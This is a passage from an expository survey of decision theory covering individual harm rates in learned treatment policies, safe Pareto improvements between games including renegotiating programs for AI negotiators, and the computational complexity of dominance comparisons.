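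To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues need to know how a patient's outcomes under two actions are related, which ordinary data do not show. They assume a particular form for this relationship, called a copula, with a correlation ρ that the analyst chooses. They also assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate of action a relative to a′ is

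Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ),

where r and r′ are the average outcomes, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The estimated harm rate depends heavily on ρ. If the new action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2, the estimated rate is 36% when ρ is 0, 31% when it is 0.5, 13% when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. But for any ρ the clinic chose, the estimate would be the same for f and k unless the records contained something that distinguished the variants.

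They tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with a harm penalty | 4.901 to 5.701 | 0.065 to 0.130 |

Across three values of β and three of ρ, the penalty cut the harm rate by between half and three quarters, and the average outcome by 6% to 19%. The paper reports the same harm rate, 0.268, for the policy without a penalty at every ρ, although the formula would make it vary. The analysis therefore seems to vary ρ when learning the policy but not when measuring the harm, so it doesn't show how uncertain the measured rates are.

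Li and colleagues prove only that, with enough data, the learned policy's harm comes close to that of the best policy under the penalty, and that policy may still harm many people. Their harm rate also compares only the immediate outcomes at each step, so a treatment that looks better every month but slowly makes a patient harder to treat would count as harmless.

### Should individual harm count?

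Li and colleagues appeal to the medical principle of doing no harm, which supports the complaint of patients whom k leaves worse off. If the clinic could choose between f and k, which offer identical chances, it might seem obvious that it should choose f and harm nobody.

Francis and Gustafsson argue the opposing view, that only the chances of each outcome matter. Under f, patients with s3 get lasting symptoms and patients with s2 recover slowly. Under k, these outcomes are reversed, and the two groups are equally large. The only reason to call k harmful is that the old treatment, b, happened to be good for patients with s2. If b had given (B,C,B) instead of (B,B,C), f would be the harmful choice and k would harm nobody. Patients with s3 could reasonably object to the clinic favoring the group that was already doing better.

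The harm rate also treats acting and not acting differently. Keeping b counts as harmless, although half of all patients would do better on f. If f were already in use, a switch to b would have a harm rate of 0.5. A clinic that tries to minimize harm relative to its baseline thus favors its current policy, much as Bewley's inertia does. This protection is incomplete, because harm rates can add up. Ten changes that each harm a different 5% of patients could leave half of all patients worse off than under the original policy.

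Easwaran's doubt about what would have happened under an act not chosen applies here too. If a treatment's effect is partly random, ρ may have no true value for better data to reveal, and the harm rate may not be well defined.

Consent also matters. If patients don't know their variant, care only about their own outcome, and rank the outcomes as the clinic does, they would all prefer k to b because k gives them better chances. Refusing to offer k to protect them would override that shared preference. The case for counting harm is stronger when people have no say in the change, or when some of them already know it will make them worse off.

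Finding out who would be harmed is often better than deciding how much the harm should count. With a test that separated s2 from s3, the clinic could give f to patients with s2 and k to everyone else. The outcomes would be (A,B,B), which is at least as good as b for every patient and better for three quarters of them.

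## Safe improvements between games with unpredictable play

The results of a policy often depend on how others respond to it. Two countries might adopt a new procedure for settling border disputes without knowing how they would act under either the old procedure or the new one. If nobody can assign probabilities to these actions, the countries cannot compare the expected values of the two procedures. But they can sometimes still show that the change makes both of them better off.

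### Games with several equilibria

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players act at the same time, and the combination they choose is the game's outcome. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own action.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. The first number in each cell is Player 1's utility.

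| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which each dares with probability 1/6. The players may not reach any of them, because both might dare, each expecting the other to swerve. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, think the problem of predicting which equilibrium people will play is unsolved and probably unsolvable.

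This makes it hard to agree on anything better. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average, but a player who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse. Players may also claim to expect 5, whatever they really believe, to get a better deal (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

### Outcome correspondences

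Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who chooses which game other people will play. She cannot predict how they would play any one game, but she may know how their play in one game relates to their play in another. An outcome correspondence between games X and Y states such a relation using a rule Φ, which gives a set of outcomes of Y for each outcome of X. The claim X ∼_Φ Y means that if X would result in outcome x, Y would result in one of the outcomes in Φ(x).

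An assignment picks one outcome for every game on the menu, and it is allowed if it fits all the correspondences the principal assumes. Y is a safe improvement on X if Y's outcome is at least as good as X's in every allowed assignment. If "at least as good" means every player does at least as well, Y is a safe Pareto improvement on X. This comparison uses only each player's ranking of outcomes, but the ranking must cover the outcomes of both games.

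Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a safe improvement is a case of dominance. The games are the acts, the allowed assignments are the states, and Y is at least as good as X in every state. A state therefore specifies how people would play each game on the menu, much as "I would pass only if I studied" described what would happen under each of a student's options. The principal's choice of game does not affect which state is actual. But defining states this way assumes there is a fact about how people would have played a game they never played, so Easwaran's doubt about coins that nobody flips applies here too.

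Their definition differs slightly from state-by-state dominance because it counts every game as a safe improvement on itself. Their strict version requires a better outcome in every allowed assignment.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say they know of no related technical work on dominance in decision theory. One reason may be that Savage and his successors take the set of states as given, whereas here the main task is to find out which states are possible. If the principal assumes no relation between games X and Y, any outcome of X can be paired with any outcome of Y. Y is then a safe improvement on X only if Y's worst outcomes are at least as good as X's best, which is close to what Li called obvious dominance.

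### Two assumptions and five rules

Most work on safe Pareto improvements makes two assumptions about play:

- **Dominated actions do not matter.** People never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than another whatever the other players do), and removing it does not change how they play.
- **People play isomorphic games in the same way.** Two games are isomorphic if we can match their actions so that each player's utility v in one game becomes m·v + b in the other, with m above zero. The values of m and b can differ between players. The assumption covers games without strictly dominated actions, and says that the outcomes of the two games match.

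The second assumption is natural for players who maximize expected utility, because changing the zero point and unit of their utilities does not change their best choices. Games that match only in how the players rank outcomes may be played differently. For example, replacing −9 with −9,000 in Chicken preserves each player's ranking, but would make most drivers more careful. So the principal can compare outcomes using rankings alone, but she needs numerical utilities to establish which outcomes of the two games correspond.

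Oesterheld and Conitzer use five rules to derive new correspondences from those already assumed:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | X ∼_Φ Y and Y ∼_Ψ Z | if X results in x, Z results in an outcome that Ψ allows for some member of Φ(x) |
| Intersection | X ∼_Φ Y and X ∼_Ξ Y | if X results in x, Y results in an outcome that is in both Φ(x) and Ξ(x) |
| Reflexivity | no premises | X has the same outcome as itself |
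| Symmetry | X ∼_Φ Y | the same relation holds from Y to X |
| Trivial correspondence | no premises | if X results in x, Y results in one of Y's outcomes |

Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete for arbitrary correspondences, but these rules are enough when the principal makes only the two usual assumptions.

A correspondence can leave several outcomes open. In this pair of games from Oesterheld and Conitzer, each player chooses H or L:

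| Game | Both choose H | Only Player 1 chooses H | Only Player 2 chooses H | Both choose L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Second | 9, 8 | 1, 3 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every difference between the games makes H more attractive. Anyone who would choose H in the first game would therefore plausibly choose it in the second too, while someone who would choose L in the first might choose either. The second game is still not safe, because players who would both have chosen L in the first, for 7 each, might now get 1 and 3.

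If we also assume that the players reach a pure equilibrium in each game, where both choose H or both choose L, only three possibilities remain: they choose H in both games, L in both games, or L in the first and H in the second. The second game is at least as good for both players in all three cases. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find this extra assumption questionable for games with several equilibria.

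### Chicken with Concede

The two usual assumptions are enough for an example by Sauerberg and Oesterheld. They add a third action for Player 2, Concede, which gives Player 1 a utility of 8 and Player 2 a utility of 0 whatever Player 1 does. Swerving gives Player 2 either 1 or 3, so it strictly dominates conceding.

The players agree to settle the matter with a token game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to how they will play the real game for each combination of words. They can also commit to transfer utility to each other.

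| Words or original actions (Player 1, Player 2) | Original utilities | Token utilities | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | both dare with probability 5/12, and both swerve otherwise |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays her 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays her 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays her 4 |

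The proof that the token game is a safe Pareto improvement takes three steps.

1. Concede is strictly dominated, so the players treat Chicken with Concede as ordinary Chicken.
2. Each original utility v becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, so the token game is isomorphic to ordinary Chicken. There is only one way to match the actions, because each player's four utilities are all different.
3. By transitivity, each outcome of Chicken with Concede goes with the token outcome in the same row. In every row, each player does at least as well in the token game, and at least one does better.

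The four rows are the four states, and the table is an ordinary comparison of two acts. The players can disagree completely about which row is likely and still both prefer the token game.

No single fixed deal could achieve this. Each player can get 5 in ordinary Chicken, so a deal that never left either player worse off would have to provide a total of 10. The highest total available is 8, when Player 2 concedes. Nobody would concede without an agreement, but conceding produces a total 2 higher than any outcome of ordinary Chicken, and the token game divides this surplus between the players.

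*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example without payments, in which two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim all of it or just the disputed part, and can use its navy or a diplomatic announcement. By default, both claim only the disputed part. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, they get 5 and 0. The token game raises this to 5 and 2 by having both countries claim the whole seaway and randomizing which sends its navy.

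But the figures of 5 and 2 are averages. The actual payoffs are 8 and −1 with probability 2/3, and −1 and 8 with probability 1/3, so either country can end up worse off than by default. The improvement is safe however the countries play, but the lottery they agreed to still exposes them to risk. In Chicken with Concede, the only lottery replaces a guaranteed crash, so it cannot make anyone worse off.

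### How often safe improvements exist

To see how widely the method applies, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games in which each player had three to nine actions. They drew each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then checked whether different kinds of agreement could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| What the players can agree on | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
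|---|---|
| New utility functions for their representatives | 6.4% |
| One fixed outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with the option to destroy utility | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

The first row comes from *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022), which introduced the idea. In that paper, players send representatives to play for them. Destroying utility can help because a token game has to preserve the proportions between each player's utilities, and some available outcomes would benefit one player too much.

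Payments make a large difference because they can work even if no action is dominated. Suppose Player 1 gets 6 instead of the 5 she gets in ordinary Chicken when she dares and Player 2 swerves. The players can then raise Player 1's utilities from −9, 1, 3 and 6 to −6, 2, 3.6 and 6 without changing Player 2's.

Player 2 cannot gain in this example. The outcome (6, 1) has the highest total, so improving it for one player would make it worse for the other, and both utilities must stay fixed. Player 2's utility of 1 lies between her lowest and highest. A linear change to her utilities that keeps 1 fixed and raises those on one side of it must lower those on the other, so none of them can change. Player 1's fixed utility of 6 is her highest, so her other utilities can move towards it.

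This pattern is common in the random games. With payments, only one player can gain in 33% of all games, which is 71% of the games that have a safe improvement. Both can gain in about 13% of all games. When only one player can gain, the other loses nothing, but she has no reason of her own to sign and might ask for something in return. These frequencies are for games whose payoffs are independent random numbers, and real conflicts may have quite different payoffs.

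If several safe improvements exist, the players have to choose one, and this can reproduce the original conflict. In games where both players could gain from a token game with payments but preferred different versions, each player's favorite version gave the other on average only 9% of her largest possible gain. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, gave each player 62% on average.

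In ordinary Chicken, payments alone don't help, because three of the four outcomes tie for the highest total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside bettor. The players promise that if the token outcome is "dare, dare", they will avoid the crash and pay the bettor the 24 units of utility this saves. Each player still ends up with −9 in that case. Before playing, they sell the bettor this promise and share the price, so both are better off in every state. If the bettor thinks that each player will dare with probability 1/6, the promise is worth 2/3 to him. Only the bettor needs probabilities, because he is making an ordinary bet.

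### Whether people play the new game like the old one

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that isomorphic games have matching outcomes. People can react to features that the utilities leave out, such as the names of the actions or what others have done in similar cases. Thomas Schelling called outcomes that stand out because of such features focal points, and Oesterheld and Conitzer use them to explain how players might coordinate in some of their examples. If writing "dare" on paper feels less serious than driving at another car, players may dare more often in the token game than in Chicken, even though the two games' utilities are isomorphic.

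The guarantee would then fail. Players who would both have swerved in the original game, for 3 each, would get −2 each if they both wrote "dare".

If each player dares independently with probability q, each expects 3 − 12q² in the original game and 4 − 6q² in the token game. At the equilibrium with q = 1/6, each expects about 2.67 in the original game. They expect less than this in the token game only if they dare more than 47% of the time, almost three times as often as at that equilibrium. In this example, then, a moderate change in behavior means that an improvement is no longer certain, but the players still gain on average. However, this calculation uses probabilities, which the players wanted to avoid.

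The bettor's scheme can also influence play directly. If the players could make commitments before the sale, they would have a reason to make bad outcomes more likely, since that raises the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the bettor has no influence on play, and that the price does not change what the players believe about each other.

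Commitments also have to be credible. Token games make this easier than giving representatives new utility functions does, because anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises. To check a representative's utility function, the other side would need to see how it makes decisions.

Players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default do not need to assume that people treat isomorphic games alike. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show in their 2025 paper that if all players can do this, and can jointly commit to act on what is revealed, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for one player and no worse for anyone else. The players agree to replace the inefficient outcome with the better one.

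### Programs that renegotiate

Computer programs may be able to reveal their defaults, because other programs can read their code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who each submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. Unlike the players considered so far, these players assign probabilities, which can be wrong, to what the other will submit, and they maximize expected utility.

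In one of their examples, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same time slot.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably give in to a program that always insists on its own slot. Each then submits a program that always insists, and the two people do not meet.

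A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs replace that outcome with the same improvement, carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

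If both assistants replace every failure to meet with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0 in those cases, so adding the same replacement rule to both defaults cannot make either person worse off. But this does not yet show that each person would choose to add it. Either person might fear that a willingness to renegotiate would weaken their position.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player always does at least as well in expectation by turning her program into one that renegotiates, provided she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. Whatever program the other player submits, renegotiation either fails and leaves the result unchanged, or succeeds and gives her a result at least as good. This is a dominance argument in which the states are the other player's possible programs, so it holds whatever probabilities she gives them. If she also prefers to renegotiate when her expected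 utility is equal, she will always renegotiate.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about punishment, which rules out an opponent who demands more from any program that is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such an opponent is implausible, because when renegotiation fails, the program treats him exactly as its default would have. They leave open which realistic conditions would violate their assumptions.

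### A guaranteed minimum

Renegotiation still fails if the two programs specify different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

Suppose the assistants can also randomize between slots, and Player 1 accepts her favorite result, (3, 1), and any result that gives neither player more than that. If Player 2 likewise accepts (1, 3) and any result that gives neither player more than that, the two sets overlap in the results that give each player at most 1, and the rule picks (1, 1). If Player 2 also accepts (3, 1), Player 1 can still get it. She has therefore protected herself against a failure to meet without giving up the chance of her favorite result.

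The general theorem concerns each player's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 for both in the meeting example. Under assumptions about beliefs similar to those for simple renegotiation, a player whose program might leave her with less than this minimum can change it without lowering her expected payoff. When both players make this change, both get at least their minimum. The change adds outcomes that bring both players up to their minimum, but these outcomes give the other player more than his minimum only if he would have had more anyway. He therefore has no reason to respond by removing outcomes that she likes.

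Players do not always have a reason to go further. If Player 1 also offered to accept (2, 2), Player 2 might stop accepting (3, 1) in the hope of getting (2, 2) instead. In ordinary Chicken, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each player, which is much better than −9 but worse than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

The proofs also take the players' beliefs as given. If people learned that programs usually renegotiate, they might choose more aggressive defaults, since a clash would harm them less. Players would still get at least the minimum if the assumptions held, but some who would otherwise have reached a good agreement might get only the minimum. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an informal account of this work from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, also warns that aggressive commitments become more credible, and so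 more attractive, when others can read a program's code.

The results also assume an idealized setting in which players submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. If one side moves first in a negotiation, its decision to use a renegotiating program could reveal private information to the other side. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case to future work.

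## The computational cost of dominance comparisons

In most settings, qualitative decision rules have not led to faster algorithms, although Brafman and Tennenholtz said that interest in them came partly from the hope that simpler tools would do so. Comparing two options by rankings usually takes about as long as comparing them by expected utility, and sometimes far longer. The running time depends much more on how the states and outcomes are represented than on which method is used.

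### Classes of problem

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how the work grows with the size of the input:

- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly.
- **co-NP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence.
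- **PP** contains the questions that ask whether more than half of all candidates pass a quick check.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A question is hard for a class if a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. PP contains NP and co-NP, and PSPACE contains PP. Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than P, but most researchers believe they all are.

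### States listed in a table

If the clinic can list its states in a table, every comparison is easy. Checking state-by-state dominance takes one pass down the table. Checking likely dominance also takes one pass, with a running total of the probability that each treatment does better. For stochastic dominance, the clinic sorts each treatment's outcomes from worst to best and then makes one pass.

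Computing expected utility also takes one pass, so the ordinal rules are no faster. With many options, they can be slower. For 100 treatments, expected utility needs 100 scores, while a rule that compares treatments in pairs may need 4,950 comparisons.

### States described by yes-or-no facts

Suppose the clinic describes each patient by 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient smokes. Each combination of facts is a state, so there are 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. The clinic can't list them all, but it may have a short program for each treatment that calculates the outcome for any patient.

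The difficulty of each comparison follows from the definition of the rule and two standard results about logical formulas. It is NP-complete to decide whether at least one combination of facts makes a formula true, and PP-complete to decide whether more than half of the combinations do.

Checking state-by-state dominance, which means that a new treatment is at least as good as the baseline in every state, is co-NP-complete. It is in co-NP because one patient for whom the new treatment does worse proves that the answer is no. It is co-NP-hard because checking that a formula is unsatisfiable reduces to it. Given any formula about patients, suppose the baseline always gives a slow recovery, and the new treatment gives lasting symptoms if the formula is true and a slow recovery otherwise. The new treatment then passes the check exactly when no possible patient makes the formula true.

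Dominance also requires a state in which the new treatment does better. A designer usually knows of one, because she made the change to help somebody, but knowing it does not make it easier to check that the new treatment does no worse in every other state.

Comparing two treatments by likely dominance with probabilities is PP-complete. To show that it is PP-hard, suppose all combinations of facts are equally likely, the new treatment succeeds exactly when a formula is true, and the baseline succeeds exactly when it is false. The rule then prefers the new treatment if more than half of the combinations make the formula true. To show that the problem is in PP, pick a combination at random and choose the treatment that does better there, tossing a coin if they tie. This procedure chooses the new treatment with probability greater than one half exactly when the rule prefers it.

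When success and failure are the only outcomes, expected utility gives the same ranking as stochastic dominance, so using it requires solving the same hard problem. Stochastic dominance requires a similar comparison for each outcome level above the worst, so the clinic example requires three.

**Likely dominance with a possibility ordering.** Here the clinic only has to find the most plausible state in which each treatment does better, and then compare how plausible those two states are. To find each one, it can ask whether the treatment does better in any state at or above a given level of plausibility, which is in NP. With 15 levels, four such questions per treatment are enough. The whole comparison is hard for both NP and co-NP, because the clinic has to show that one treatment does better at some level and that the other does not do better at that level or above. But it involves no counting,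 so in this case a qualitative rule probably does save work.

These results describe the worst case. SAT solvers, which search for a combination of facts that makes a formula true, can often handle thousands of variables. Sampling also helps with likely dominance, because a random sample of 10,000 patients estimates the difference between two probabilities to within 0.03, with 95% confidence. Only close comparisons are hard. But sampling cannot establish state-by-state dominance. If the new treatment did worse in one of the 1.1 trillion states, the sample would have about one chance in 110 million of including that state.

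The comparisons also become easy if the clinic writes each treatment's outcomes as a flow chart in which each question is about one fact. Each endpoint covers all the patients with a particular set of answers. To compare two charts, the clinic pairs each endpoint in one with each endpoint in the other, checks whether any patient could reach both, and if so compares their outcomes. Two charts with 50 endpoints each have only 2,500 pairs. If the facts are independent, the clinic can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each pair, so likely and stochastic dominance become easy to check too.

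### Outcomes with many features

Comparing two outcomes can itself be hard if they have many features. A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a compact language for preferences among such outcomes. Each statement specifies which value of one feature is better, given the values of some others and with everything else equal. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. She also prefers red wine if she is having meat and white if she is having fish.

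An improving flip changes one feature in a way that some statement favors. One outcome dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. A diner who has red wine with fish can improve her dinner by changing either the food or the wine. Both well-matched dinners therefore dominate both mismatched ones, but neither well-matched dinner dominates the other.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether one outcome dominates another is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because a computer can follow a chain of flips while storing only the current outcome. The proof that it is hard starts from automated planning, where each action has preconditions and effects. In 1994 Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. Goldsmith and colleagues turn planning into a question about preferences:

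1. They split each action into smaller ones that each change a single fact. An extra variable records which action is in progress, so that the parts of different actions don't get mixed up.
2. They turn each small action into a preference statement, which says that the value the action produces is better whenever its preconditions hold.

A plan corresponds to a chain of improving flips. With 40 yes-or-no features, a chain could contain over a trillion flips without repeating an outcome, so the evidence for dominance is not always short.

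Checking that a CP-net is consistent, meaning that no outcome dominates itself, is just as hard. If the diner kept her preferences about food but preferred white wine with meat and red with fish, four improving flips would lead from any dinner back to itself. Such a cycle cannot occur if the features can be ordered so that each preference depends only on earlier features. In that case, testing for dominance is in NP under certain assumptions, and in P under further ones. But the diner's original preferences have no such order, because her preferences about food and wine depend on each other.

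If the diner could instead give each feature a score and add up the scores, comparing two dinners would take one addition per feature. Without numbers, the comparison is much harder. A clinic that used a CP-net to rank its outcomes would face the same difficulty even with only one state.

### Plans with several decisions

A strategy for a series of decisions specifies what to do after each possible observation. Garcia and Sabbadin (2008), in *Complexity results and algorithms for possibilistic influence diagrams*, study diagrams that describe such problems compactly with ordinal information. Each diagram is a network of decisions, uncertain facts and goals. Each fact has a small table of plausibilities, which depend only on the facts and decisions linked to it. The plausibility of a course of events is the lowest of the relevant table entries, and its value is its lowest score on any goal.

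Their version of Savage's omelette example uses a scale from 0 to 5. A fresh egg has plausibility 5 and a rotten one 3. A six-egg omelette scores 5, a five-egg omelette 3 and no omelette 0. Wasting a good egg limits the value to 2, and dirtying a cup limits it to 4.

| Strategy | Value if fresh | Value if rotten | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the egg into the bowl | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
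| Break it into a cup, and add it if fresh | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Throw it away unopened | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Garcia and Sabbadin report that optimistic problems are easier to solve than pessimistic ones. This is because describing one plausible course of events that turns out well is enough to show that some strategy has a high optimistic score, which puts the question in NP. A high pessimistic score requires every sufficiently plausible course of events to turn out well, and the strategy may also need an entry for each of a huge number of possible observations.

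Dynamic programming can often quickly solve a problem that is small enough to draw as a full tree of decisions and chance events. It starts with the last decisions, keeps the best action at each, and works back to the beginning. It considers each branch only once, although the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

Working backwards relies on weak monotonicity, the condition that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when both become part of the same larger plan. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, show that this condition holds for optimistic and pessimistic possibilistic utility, Giang and Shenoy's pairs, and likely dominance with a possibility ordering. Fargier et al. compare strategies by how plausible each outcome is, ignoring any link between the strategies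 through the states. Working backwards finds a best strategy in polynomial time under any of these rules. Indifference is not transitive under likely dominance, which doesn't matter for finding one best strategy but would make it harder to find them all.

Expected utility also meets the condition, so these rules match its speed without improving on it.

The condition fails for possibilistic Choquet integrals, which combine ordinal plausibility with numerical utilities. The pessimistic version adds up the steps in utility, like the formula for expected utility used with stochastic dominance. But it weights each step by how certain the option is to reach that level, where certainty is 1 minus the plausibility of falling short. In an example that Fargier and colleagues give, a chooser compares two options at a later decision:

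| Option | Plausibility of utility 0 | Plausibility of the middle outcome | Plausibility of utility 1 | Score alone | Score in the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.5 (utility 0.51) | 1 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| L′ | 0.1 | 0.6 (utility 0.5) | 1 | 0.650 | 0.675 |

The chooser reaches this decision with plausibility only 0.55, and otherwise faces a very good prospect. In the whole plan, this limits the plausibility of the middle outcome of L′ to 0.55, which raises the score of L′. The plausibility of L's middle outcome was already below that limit, so the score of L stays the same. A chooser who works backwards would keep L and discard the better plan. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy under these integrals is NP-hard.

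### Sets of probabilities and sets of models

Bewley's rule prefers one act to another if every distribution in a set gives it higher expected utility. In *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) study sets defined by a finite list of linear constraints, such as "s1 is at least as likely as s2". The smallest advantage in expected utility of one act over another is then the optimal value of a linear program, which can be computed in polynomial time if the states are listed explicitly.

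If s1 may tie with the other two variants, the distributions that fit the doctors' original ranking form a line segment. At one end s1 is certain, and at the other all three variants have probability 1/3. One treatment's advantage over another changes at a constant rate along the segment, so the clinic only has to check the ends. Treatment g beats b by 0.3 when s1 is certain and by about 0.07 when the variants are equally likely.

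Linear programs are not enough if the clinic describes its uncertainty by a network of facts and assumes that some of them are independent, because independence constraints multiply unknown probabilities together, which makes the problem nonlinear. Finding the lowest or highest probability of an event in such a network is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to questions in PP. If the network's links are sparse enough, the problem is in NP.

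Working backwards can also fail with sets of distributions. Kikuti and colleagues adapt an example from Teddy Seidenfeld in which a person uses maxmin expected utility. The actions she would choose later are not part of the plan that is best when judged from the start. She must either compare all the plans at once and commit to one, or accept a worse plan that she knows she will follow. Kikuti and colleagues take the second approach, partly because nobody with limited resources could compare every plan.

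In safe policy improvement, the models that fit the data may also be too numerous to list. If each of 100 situation-action pairs has two extreme possibilities, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Dynamic programming can still easily find the worst model for a single policy. But finding the model in which a new policy gains least over the baseline is harder, because the same model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline.

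Petrik and colleagues search for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain, which is an NP-hard problem. They prove that even this check of a single policy is NP-hard. In their proof, each choice of transitions represents an assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula. The gap between the two policies' returns reaches its extreme value exactly when the assignment makes the formula true.

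Comparing the new policy's lowest value with the baseline's highest is easy because the clinic can consider each policy separately, but that test can reject even the baseline. The comparison within each model also becomes easy if the clinic knows exactly what happens under the baseline. The baseline then has the same value in every model, so the clinic only has to find the policy with the best worst case, which takes polynomial time.

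### Safe improvements between games

A principal who chooses between games faces a similar problem if she assumes many outcome correspondences. Finding an assignment of outcomes that satisfies all the correspondences is like coloring a map so that neighboring countries have different colors, and is NP-complete in general.

This is why deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because one allowed assignment with a worse outcome shows that the improvement is not safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is hard by turning any puzzle of the map-coloring kind into a question about games:

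1. For each unknown in the puzzle, create a game whose outcomes are the unknown's possible values, plus an extra outcome called "none".
2. Choose correspondences that allow only two cases: either every one of these games results in "none", or their outcomes solve the puzzle.
3. Add a game X that gives the two players 2 and 1 in the first case, and 4 and 0 in the second.
4. Add a game Y that always gives them 3 and 2.

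Game Y gives Player 1 more than 2 but less than 4, and Player 2 more than 1, so it is a safe Pareto improvement on X exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that nobody could infer such correspondences from the games' utilities alone, although focal points might make them plausible.

Their five rules for deriving correspondences run in polynomial time, because they combine at most three games at a time and each useful round rules out at least one pair of outcomes. Unless P equals NP, such rules must therefore miss some safe improvements. For example, four countries that all border one another cannot be colored with three colors so that neighbors differ, but the rules never detect the contradiction because any three of the countries can be.

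The rules are more powerful if the correspondences are max-closed. This means the principal can order each game's outcomes so that, whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher outcome from each game. The order can be unrelated to anyone's preferences.

The earlier pair of games with actions H and L is an example. When the players reach a pure equilibrium in each game, the allowed pairs are (H,H), (L,L) and (L,H). With H above L in both games, combining any two of these pairs gives another allowed pair. The coloring puzzle has no suitable order. The condition would require any two neighbors to have different top-ranked colors, and three colors are too few for four countries to each have a different one.

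Jeavons and Cooper proved in 1995 that the rules always detect a contradiction among max-closed constraints. If the rules have ruled out all the pairs they can and every game still has a possible outcome, then assigning each game its highest remaining outcome satisfies every correspondence. This is because, for any two games, the top outcome of each is still compatible with some outcome of the other, which is no higher than the other's top outcome. By max-closedness, the two top outcomes are then compatible with each other.

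To check whether Y is a safe improvement on X, the principal can take each pair of outcomes in which Y would be worse, suppose that the pair occurs, and apply the rules. If every supposition leads to a contradiction, Y is a safe improvement. This check takes polynomial time because the number of pairs is limited and adding a single pair keeps the correspondences max-closed.

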